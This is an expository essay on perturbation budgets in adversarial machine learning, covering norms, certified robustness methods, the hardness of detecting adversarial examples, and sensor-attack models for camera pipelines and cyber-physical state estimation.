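# Perturbation budgets in adversarial robustness: assuming, enforcing and verifying limits on the attacker

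## What a perturbation budget is and what depends on it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-studied kind is a slightly altered version of an ordinary input, such as a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. A perturbation budget is the limit that a researcher assumes on the size of that alteration. Most published results on adversarial robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand such inputs, hold only for attackers who stay within the budget. A real attacker may exceed the budget unless something prevents it. In systems that take their inputs from cameras or other sensors, whether anything does depends on the equipment between the world and the model.

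The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked with GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. For each pixel value they computed whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the network's error, and then moved every value by the same small step in the harmful direction:

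x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error that training reduces. The step ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. A person cannot see the change, but the network's label went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still presents the problem this way, opening with a panda and a very small distance between two images.

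### Perturbations, threat models and norms

The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x between the input x′ that the model receives and the reference input x, which it would have received without the attacker. In an experiment, the researcher has both inputs and can compute δ, but a deployed system normally receives only x′.

The budget is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting malware past a filter. Knowledge ranges from only being able to send queries to having a complete copy of the model, and the paper recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The budget belongs under capabilities, usually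 in the form "the distance between x and x′ is at most ε".

Distance needs a definition, and the usual ones are norms, which are measures of the size of a perturbation. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness values 100, 150, 200 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker turns it into 103, 150, 196 and 50, so the perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed entries, here 2. Other perturbations of the same image come out quite differently:

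| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 0, −60, 0) | 60 | 60 | 1 |

A budget of 4 in the ℓ∞ norm admits the first two and excludes the third, while a budget of one changed pixel admits only the third. The number ε therefore has no meaning without a specified norm and scale. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a change of 4 levels becomes 4/255, or about 0.016.

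Once the norm and ε are fixed, a researcher can ask how often a model errs under the worst perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is usually intractable, so most researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the errors. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, against an iterative attack with full access to the network. Such figures have often proved too high, which is the main reason researchers want proofs of robustness. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up studies showed to be less robust than first reported.

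### Certificates

A certificate is a proof of a conditional statement about one input:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x),

where f(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. The size up to which a method can prove this is the certified radius at x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, separate the robustness of a model from the ability to prove it. A model may be hard to fool and offer no way of showing so. A linear classifier is the opposite case, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary follows from a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny. The statement concerns stability only (a certificate can cover a wrong answer too), and its practical value hangs on the "if". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this explicit: the guarantee rules out a change of class "if we know" that any attacker is ε-bounded in the certified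 norm.

Randomized smoothing is a good method to work through, because its radius is a short formula. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. Given an input, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times over, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the class that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following. If f returns the leading class on noisy copies with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, then the output of g stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

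r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

In brightness levels, a budget of 0.64 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 levels, or a hundred values by 16 levels each. If the attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image equally, each can change by less than half a level.

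The proof is based on the worst classifier f that is compatible with the two probabilities. A perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ, and the worst classifier for this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to it. With two classes, its probability of returning the leading class drops from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, that probability reaches one half when ‖δ‖₂ is 0.64, and beyond this point the vote can change. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. The theorem assumes nothing about how f works inside, so it applies to very large networks. It does require pA and pB, which must be estimated by sampling for a neural network, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

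Accuracy is lower at larger radii. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. The model that did best at the larger radius classified 44% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% for the model that did best at the smaller one.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses interval bound propagation to train provably robust networks. The method replaces each pixel value with the range from ε below it to ε above it, then computes, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every value inside the network. If the lowest possible score of the winning class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm up to ε can change the predicted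 class.

A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the network's scores never change by more than L times the change in the input. Dividing the gap between the two highest scores by L√2 gives an ℓ2 radius within which the predicted class cannot change. Brau and colleagues stress that computing this radius takes only one run of the network.

### How a research convention became a limit on attackers

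Small budgets began as a finding about models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a model assign it to a chosen wrong class. They showed a set of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, classified as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. They had not set a budget, so the small distortion was a result of the search. It was surprising because a change too small to see does not normally alter what a picture shows.

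Goodfellow and colleagues then fixed ε in advance. They argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, a sensible classifier should not react to differences that the sensor or storage format would discard. This argument is about how a classifier should behave, not what an attacker can do. They set it aside in the same paper when they used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on the grounds that the images are nearly black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

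The budget takes on a second meaning in the work of Mądry and colleagues, who attach to each input a set of allowed perturbations that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". For images, they chose an ℓ∞ ball to capture perceptual similarity, so a rough measure of what people notice came to represent what attackers can do. They had to define the set because their training method searches it for the worst perturbation. They also called for better notions of similarity, but the convention spread. Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper in their survey gave the attacker a random test image and a norm budget, and they doubted that these rules described any real attacker.

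Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to measure against, and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. That seems right, but a model that withstands small changes may still fail under realistic attacks. A small ε therefore makes a successful attack more alarming but limits what a successful defence shows. The defence's relevance to a deployed system then depends on whether attackers of that system are confined to ε.

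### Assuming, enforcing and verifying

Assuming a budget means taking ε as given in a proof or an evaluation. Robustness theory works this way well beyond image classifiers. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an overview with examples from wireless sensing and communication, calls a system robust if its cost function stays below a tolerance for every value in an uncertainty set, which must be supplied before the analysis begins.

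Enforcing a budget means building the system so that larger perturbations either cannot reach the model or are rejected before the model acts on them. Verifying a budget means getting evidence, before or during operation, that perturbations stay within it.

Suppose a manufacturer states ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for a network that recognises road signs. A certificate for that ε assumes that perturbations stay within the budget and gives no evidence that they do. Enforcing the budget would require a component that blocks larger changes, such as one of 9/255. Verifying it would require a measurement, perhaps bench tests in which engineers try to push larger changes through the camera, or a monitor that runs while the car drives. Either can exist without the other, since a component may block larger changes although nobody has tested it, and a test may show that perturbations exceed the budget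 without stopping them. Both are harder than they sound, because the budget limits the difference between the original image x and the perturbed image x′, and the car has only x′.

### The sensing chain of a car camera

Such a difference could arise at several points in the sensing chain, the path from the road to the model. Light passes through a lens onto an image sensor (the sensing element), which converts it into electrical charge. Electronics digitise the charge into pixel values, and a data link carries the frame to a computer, where software crops, rescales and normalises it before the model receives it. ε applies to the numbers that enter the model, at the end of this chain, but an attacker can intervene much earlier.

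The first place is the scene itself. Gilmer and colleagues judge that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can make essentially any modification to the sign or its surroundings, including adding stickers, putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels of a grey image and changes each by 200 levels produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 25 times the radius in the smoothing example. The reference input, the frame the camera would have recorded if nobody had touched the sign, does not exist.

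The second is the sensing element. An attacker can direct light at the camera without touching anything on the road. Sending a sensor a physical signal that makes it report something false is called spoofing. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and satellite navigation receivers can also be spoofed. For radio-based sensing, Wang and colleagues list jamming and interference among the ordinary uncertainties a designer has to expect. A camera does impose one limit, since no pixel can go below black or above white. On the 0-to-1 scale, that is an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which allows an attacker to replace the entire picture.

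At the next stage, the data link, someone with access to the cable or to a device along it could alter or replace frames on their way to the computer. A plain link does not limit the size of these changes.

The last is the software. Carlini and colleagues mention that an unconstrained attacker might cause errors in the data processing pipeline, and they place such attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. They also point out that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the adversary edits the pixels directly. In a car, that would take access to the link or to the software, and an attacker with such access could overwrite the whole frame, so they would keep the change below ε only by choice.

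A certificate for the sign-recognition network protects this car only if no perturbation larger than ε can get in by any of these routes. We therefore need to know which of these stages, if any, limit the attacker to ε.

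## Proofs about single inputs: what a certificate covers and why the input cannot show a breach

A certificate holds for one input, in one norm, up to one size of perturbation. If nothing in the sensing chain limits the attacker to that size, we have to ask how much of the guarantee still holds and whether the system could at least detect a larger perturbation.

### What remains beyond the radius

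A classifier's certificate guarantees very little about perturbations larger than the certified radius. In the smoothing example, the class may or may not change once the perturbation exceeds 0.64. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different class. The true distance may be much larger, but nobody can tell from the certificate whether it is.

The leading class's share of the vote falls more gradually. By the worst-case formula for smoothing, that class still has a probability of at least 0.1 under a perturbation of 1.28, twice the radius. This lower bound does not help a car, because the smoothed classifier returns only the class that wins the vote.

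A network whose output is a number keeps more of its guarantee. If F has the Lipschitz constant L, then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs, however far apart. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, with a constant of 2 metres per unit of ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of 0.5 can shift the estimate by at most 1 metre, and a perturbation of 1.0 by at most 2 metres. If the manufacturer had assumed a budget of 0.5, an attacker who doubles it can double the error, but the bound does not suddenly disappear.

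The bound becomes too loose to use fairly quickly as the perturbation grows. A sticker with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7, like the one on the stop sign, could shift the estimate by up to 31 metres. An attacker who replaces a whole 224 × 224 colour image can reach a norm of 388, for which the bound is 776 metres. The engineer also has to know the constant L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers usually gives a figure that is far too pessimistic, as Brau and colleagues note, and they add that attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite constant on unrestricted inputs.

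A classifier's output jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually, so only the scores behind the class can be Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, gave the winning class a lead of 10.2, yet a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to remove it. A Lipschitz-bounded network, whose lead can shrink only at a limited rate, had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large lead is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known.

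Sampling is one limit on how large a radius can be certified. Suppose an operator runs a smoothed classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and accepts a risk of one in a thousand that the certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gets the same class, the operator can only conclude that pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This limits the radius to 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5, while the sticker is eight times larger.

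The task also limits how large a certified radius can be. If two images with different correct labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep its output constant up to distance D around either one. A certificate for a useful classifier therefore cannot cover an attacker who can turn a picture of a stop sign into one of a speed-limit sign.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use this limit in a theorem about whole populations of inputs. They assume that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that a change of up to ε never alters the correct label. Under these assumptions, the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at ε is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker within ε. The bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is their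 main reason for preferring certificates to tests with known attacks. The same figure guarantees no accuracy above zero against an attacker who exceeds ε.

### A radius in the wrong norm

An attacker can also leave the certified region without changing any single value by much. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Changing each of them by t produces an ℓ2 norm of t√d, and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore covers all perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of t only if t is at most about 0.0026, which is roughly two thirds of the smallest step (1/255) in an 8-bit image. A change of 8/255 in every value, which the budget in the road-sign example allows, has an ℓ2 norm of 12.2.

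Cullen and colleagues state the general rule as a theorem. A certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm covers all perturbations whose ℓq norm is at most

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r,

and for any larger ℓq norm there are perturbations that it does not cover. With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√d, as in the calculation above. In the opposite direction the factor is 1. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 covers all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to 8/255, or 0.031, and no more, because an attacker could spend the entire norm on a single value. The two budgets overlap, but neither contains the other:

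| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Within ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Within ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 in every value | 0.002 | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| 8/255 in every value | 0.031 | 12.2 | no | yes |
| 200/255 in one value | 0.78 | 0.78 | yes | no |
| 200/255 in every value of a 20 × 20 pixel patch | 0.78 | 27.2 | no | no |

Cullen and colleagues word the theorem in terms of "potential adversarial attacks", but their proof establishes only that some perturbations fall outside the certificate. Whether any of these changes the prediction depends on the network. None would if the network returned the same class for every image.

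An ℓ2 certificate needs a very large radius to cover an ℓ∞ budget. For the budget of 8/255, the manufacturer of the sign-recognition network would need a radius of 12.2, four times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified few ImageNet images. Sampling limits the certified radius to 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. The manufacturer would do better to certify in the ℓ∞ norm directly, for example with interval bounds, but this helps only if the attacker's limit is an ℓ∞ limit.

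Some changes that a person would hardly notice are large in all of these norms. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, and no perturbation is larger in any norm. Mangal and colleagues answer that norms remain useful because researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the angle. That bound becomes the budget, and someone still has to ensure that the attacker respects it.

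### Certificates for attacked inputs

A system that could detect a breach might at least stop before acting on the input. Suppose the manufacturer adds a monitor meant to raise an alarm when the perturbation in a frame x′ is larger than ε. Without the reference input, the monitor cannot measure the perturbation and can only check whether x′ looks suspicious.

A monitor that sees only the frame can sometimes detect an attack, for instance if the attacker adds coarse noise that no camera produces. But if the attacker replaces a frame showing a stop sign with a genuine frame of a speed-limit sign, the monitor receives exactly the numbers it would receive on a road with a speed-limit sign. If it raises an alarm for 1% of genuine speed-limit frames, it also raises an alarm for 1% of such replacements. It can catch more of them only by raising more false alarms. This holds for every such monitor,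 however sophisticated it is and however long it computes.

The first theorem of Cullen and colleagues states that a certificate may belong to a correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence also does not reveal whether anyone has attacked the input. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, and a classifier returns "stop" below 0 and "speed limit" above 0. A reference input at −1 has a certified radius of 1. The defender assumed a budget of 0.5, but the attacker moves the input to +3, where the certified radius is 3. The certificate there is valid, since no change smaller than 3 would alter the answer "speed limit", and its radius is larger than that of the unattacked input.

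Cullen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a smoothed classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, every image, attacked or not, would get a certificate of radius 0.34. They concede that attacked inputs may tend to get smaller certificates, because such inputs often lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In experiments, attackers have obtained large certificates for altered inputs.

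Mangal and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. They consider a model that computes a certificate for each input as it arrives and abstains if the radius is smaller than ε. According to their theorem, an input on which the model does not abstain is not an adversarial example. The proof is short:

1. The model has not abstained, so its output is the same for every input within ε of the received input x′.
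2. The attacker is norm-bounded, so the reference input x lies within ε of x′.
3. Therefore f(x) = f(x′), which means that the attack has not changed the output.

The two theorems differ only in step 2, where Mangal and colleagues assume a budget and Cullen and colleagues do not. Both are consistent with the statement that the attack does not change the output when ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r(x′), where r(x′) is the certified radius at the received input. The model can compute r(x′) but not ‖x′ − x‖. In the example on the line, r(x′) is 3 and the perturbation is 4, but the certificate would look the same if the perturbation had been zero.

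The guarantee of Mangal and colleagues is therefore useful if something else enforces the budget. Unlike certificates computed on test images, it applies to the frame that the car actually received. They consider smoothing too slow for this purpose, and report that on a small network, some methods for certifying an already trained network needed up to five minutes per input to finish on 80% of inputs. Lipschitz certificates are fast enough because engineers can compute L in advance.

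A missing certificate may be a good reason to slow the car down, but it is weak evidence of an attack. Cullen and colleagues regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable, actionable information that certification methods currently provide. Mangal and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a failed check guarantees nothing and that attackers can exploit it to make the system less useful. For example, an attacker within the budget could push a reference input with a radius of 1.5ε by ε towards the decision boundary. The remaining radius may be only 0.5ε, so the model abstains. To rule this out, the reference input would need a radius of at least 2ε. Certifiers can also fail on harmless inputs because their bounds are loose.

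All of this assumes that the certifier's code is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable weaknesses in a published certifier, two of them bugs and the third a consequence of floating-point arithmetic. One bug made the program miscalculate Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights, so someone who chose a model's initial weights could make the program certify inputs that were not robust. Brau and colleagues recount a demonstration in which the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that the power method, a common way of estimating L, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

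### Tramèr's reduction: why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

A purpose-built detector might detect attacks better than a certificate, which was not designed to do so. However, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, at least if computing time does not matter.

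A detector in his sense is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around a reference input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either returns the correct label or rejects. The first condition excludes detectors that simply reject everything. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. On receiving x′, it proceeds as follows:

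1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector returns a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. Call it z, and output the detector's label for z.
3. If there is no such z, output a random label.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector returns a label in step 1, that label is correct, because x′ lies within ε of x, where the detector never returns a wrong label. If the detector rejects x′, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The random label in step 3 is therefore never needed. The search may find some other input z instead of x, but z is within ε/2 of x′, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x, and its label is also correct.

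Error-correcting codes can likewise detect about twice as many errors as they can correct, as Tramèr notes. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, a receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, and can detect up to two errors in any message. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Step 2 requires finding an accepted input within ε/2, which for a neural network is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably at this size. Even if each of the 150,528 values could take only two settings, there would be 2^150,528 candidates. The resulting classifier is therefore impractical to run in a car, but it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim to detect attacks at ε deserves as much suspicion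 as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

Tramèr used this theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to succeed on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector, and other researchers later broke several of them. The theorem does not prove that the remaining claims are false, since an inefficient classifier might conceivably be much more robust than an efficient one.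 Tramèr considers this unlikely, and the fact that several detectors have been broken supports his view.

Results from certified methods agree quite closely with the theory. One certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

Tramèr also proved the converse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. If an input x′ passes this check and lies within ε of a reference input x around which the classifier is robust, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint must therefore have the same class as x and as x′, so x and x′ have the same class. A certifier can do this check efficiently, but it may reject more inputs than necessary. Certifying incoming frames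 can therefore double the distance covered, provided the classifier is also robust around the unseen reference inputs.

Suppose a filter in front of the sign-recognition network could use the frame alone to reject every harmful perturbation between 8/255 and 64/255, and the network itself withstood everything up to 8/255. Together they would form a robust detector at 64/255, which, by the reduction, implies a classifier that is robust at 32/255. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 44% accuracy at 13/255. Such a filter would therefore imply a more robust classifier than anyone had built.

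The filter is impossible if the attacker can replace the whole frame, as in the earlier example. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, so the implied classifier would have to be robust at 1/2. But changing each value by at most 1/2 can turn any image a uniform grey. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign could become the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can label it correctly for both, however much computing power it has.

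### What the reduction does not rule out

Computing time could matter for less powerful attackers. The classifier that Tramèr constructs is inefficient, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. For the same reason, he cannot transfer results about the computational difficulty of robust classification to detection. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical comparison of the two kinds of defence using tools from cryptography. A later, retitled version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the result comes from the paper's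 analysis of generative tasks. It is a reason to keep working on defences that respond to each input, but it does not provide such a defence for road signs.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. If an attacker puts a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner, each step has size 400, but a single patch that covers both corners would have to span nearly the entire image. Tramèr lists adversarial patches as an open problem for this reason. His theorem does not rule out a detector that is much better at finding patches than a classifier is at withstanding them.

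For sensors, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only detectors that receive the same input as the classifier. A detector with evidence about where a frame came from may be able to tell a genuine frame of a speed-limit sign from a replacement with identical pixel values. Such evidence could come from a second camera, a cryptographic code attached to the frame, or a check on the physical signal at the sensor. Earlier frames may also help, because a stop sign does not normally become a speed-limit sign from one frame to the next.

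If a designer treats this additional evidence as part of the input, the theorem applies again, now to attackers who can also manipulate that evidence. An attacker who controls only the data link may be unable to change what a second camera records, but one who puts up a fake roadside sign deceives both cameras. The protection then depends on an assumption about what the attacker can access, rather than on the content of a single frame. Engineers may be able to test that assumption on the actual equipment.

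### Partial guarantees and the charge of "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They argue that words such as "guarantee" and "certified" lead people to expect protection against attackers in general, and that an operator who believes this may neglect other safeguards. They add that a certificate can help an attacker by revealing a region where searching for an adversarial example is pointless, so they want operators to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

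They also consider the reply that a partial guarantee still improves security. They accept this but think users will probably misunderstand the guarantee, become complacent and end up with less protection. They consider a second reply, that certificates are for now meant for technical users who know the certificates' limits, and answer that non-technical colleagues will read the claims too.

Their logical point is sound, and Brau and colleagues make it too, in a 2026 tutorial that promotes certified networks. The prediction about users has much less support, because Cullen and colleagues offer no measurements of how operators behave after adopting certificates. Researchers have begun to study how people understand the guarantees of differential privacy, a technique that protects individuals by adding noise to published statistics, and Cullen and colleagues call for similar studies of certified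 robustness. Complacency is a plausible risk, but its size will remain unknown until someone does those studies.

The reply about partial guarantees is also weaker than it sounds, because a certificate rules out only some perturbations and the attacker needs only one that works. If the attacker can use a larger perturbation just as easily, ruling out the small ones does not reduce the risk, and the defender may have given up accuracy on ordinary images to get the certificate. The trade is worthwhile if exceeding ε is difficult, expensive or easy to notice. Cullen and colleagues are inconsistent on this. In one passage they call the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for the attacker's cost, and in another they deny that it measures the effort an attack requires.

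Mangal and colleagues have a better argument when, much like Carlini and colleagues, they call robustness to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement. A certificate can show that a network meets this requirement for a given input, and it can be useful even without an attacker. Brau and colleagues treat adversarial perturbations as the worst case of ordinary disturbances and note that their mathematics does not depend on intent. But they add that small perturbations of this kind rarely occur by chance, which limits the benefit.

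A certificate is useful as a statement about the network, but it supports a claim about security only if something about the equipment makes perturbations above ε harder to produce than those below it.

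## Proofs about sensor systems: limits on corrupted sensors and limits set by an alarm

Control engineers design systems that use sensor readings to operate vehicles, power grids and chemical plants. Many of their proofs assume that an attacker can corrupt only a few sensors but can change their readings by any amount. Other proofs are about systems with an alarm that compares each reading with a prediction. They show how far an attacker can push the system without setting off the alarm. Because an alarm is a piece of equipment, it might supply the limit that a certificate only assumes.

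### A budget that counts sensors

Shoukry and his co-authors use a model that is typical of this field. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014), the readings of p sensors are

y = Cx + a + noise.

The state x lists the quantities the controller needs, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The matrix C gives the reading each sensor would produce in each state without an attacker or noise. The attack vector a has a zero entry for every sensor the attacker leaves alone. The entry for a corrupted sensor can be any number and can change over time in any way, but at most s entries can be non-zero. This is an ℓ0 budget like the one for images, but it counts sensors instead of pixels.

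An estimator has to work out the state x from the sensor readings y without knowing which sensors the attacker has corrupted. It can do so only if the sensors provide enough redundancy. A system is observable if its readings over enough time steps determine the state, and it is 2s-sparse observable if it remains observable after losing any 2s sensors. Without noise, an estimator can always recover the exact state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

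To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then we can remove 2s sensors so that two different states, x₁ and x₂, produce the same readings on the rest. Divide those 2s sensors into two groups of s, A and B. If the true state is x₁, the attacker makes the sensors in A show what they would show in state x₂. If the true state is x₂, the attacker makes the sensors in B show what they would show in state x₁. The estimator receives the same readings in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

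The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the attacker corrupted at most s sensors, and two states each match the readings of all but at most s sensors. At least p − 2s sensors then match both states. Since these sensors alone determine the state, the two states must be identical. The estimator can therefore look for a state that matches all but at most s sensors, and it will find only one.

If the attacker corrupts half of the sensors or more, recovery is impossible, because removing 2s sensors would leave none. Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. The system only has to stay observable after losing any s sensors, because the p − s unattacked sensors then cannot be consistent with a wrong state. The same factor of two, between s sensors for detection and 2s for recovery, appears in Tramèr's reduction. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015)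 proves the recovery condition again in terms of error-correcting codes.

Having more unattacked sensors than corrupted ones is not always enough to work out a system's true state. Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and an attacker can corrupt one of the three. If the attacker adds 50 metres to one position sensor's readings, the two position sensors disagree, and the speed sensor can't be used to tell which is wrong because the vehicle could have the same speed in either place. Adding a third position sensor makes the system 2-sparse observable, since removing any two sensors leaves at least one that measures position, and speed can be calculated from successive positions.

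### Three sensors of one quantity

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, each with an error of at most 0.1 degrees, and the designer assumes that at most one is corrupted (s = 1). The estimator finds the range of temperatures within 0.1 degrees of at least two readings and returns the middle of that range.

Suppose the true temperature is 10 degrees and three sensors read 10.0, 10.1 and 50. The estimator returns 10.05 and marks the third sensor as corrupted. A reading of 5 million would have had the same effect. A subtler reading of 10.2 would move the estimate to 10.1, so the attacker can influence the estimate, but no more than ordinary noise can.

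Now the attacker corrupts two sensors, and the readings are 10.0, 50 and 50.1. The estimator returns 50.05 and marks the first sensor as corrupted, although it is the only one the attacker has not touched. A true temperature of 50 degrees and a single corrupted sensor could produce the same three readings, so no estimator that receives only these readings can detect that the assumption s = 1 is false. The guarantee also fails abruptly, because the error is about 0.1 degrees with one corrupted sensor and whatever the attacker chooses with two.

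Real noise often has no strict maximum, so two unattacked sensors may disagree by more than expected. Mishra and his co-authors handle this case with Kalman filters, the standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings. For three sensors, their algorithm runs one filter for each pair and checks over many time steps whether the pair's readings differ from the filter's estimate by more than noise would explain. If it checks enough time steps, the average squared error is very probably no larger than the worst pair would give without an attack. They show that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because an attacker can set a corrupted sensor to zero, which leaves only the information from the others. They assume that the attacker cannot foresee the noise of unattacked sensors.

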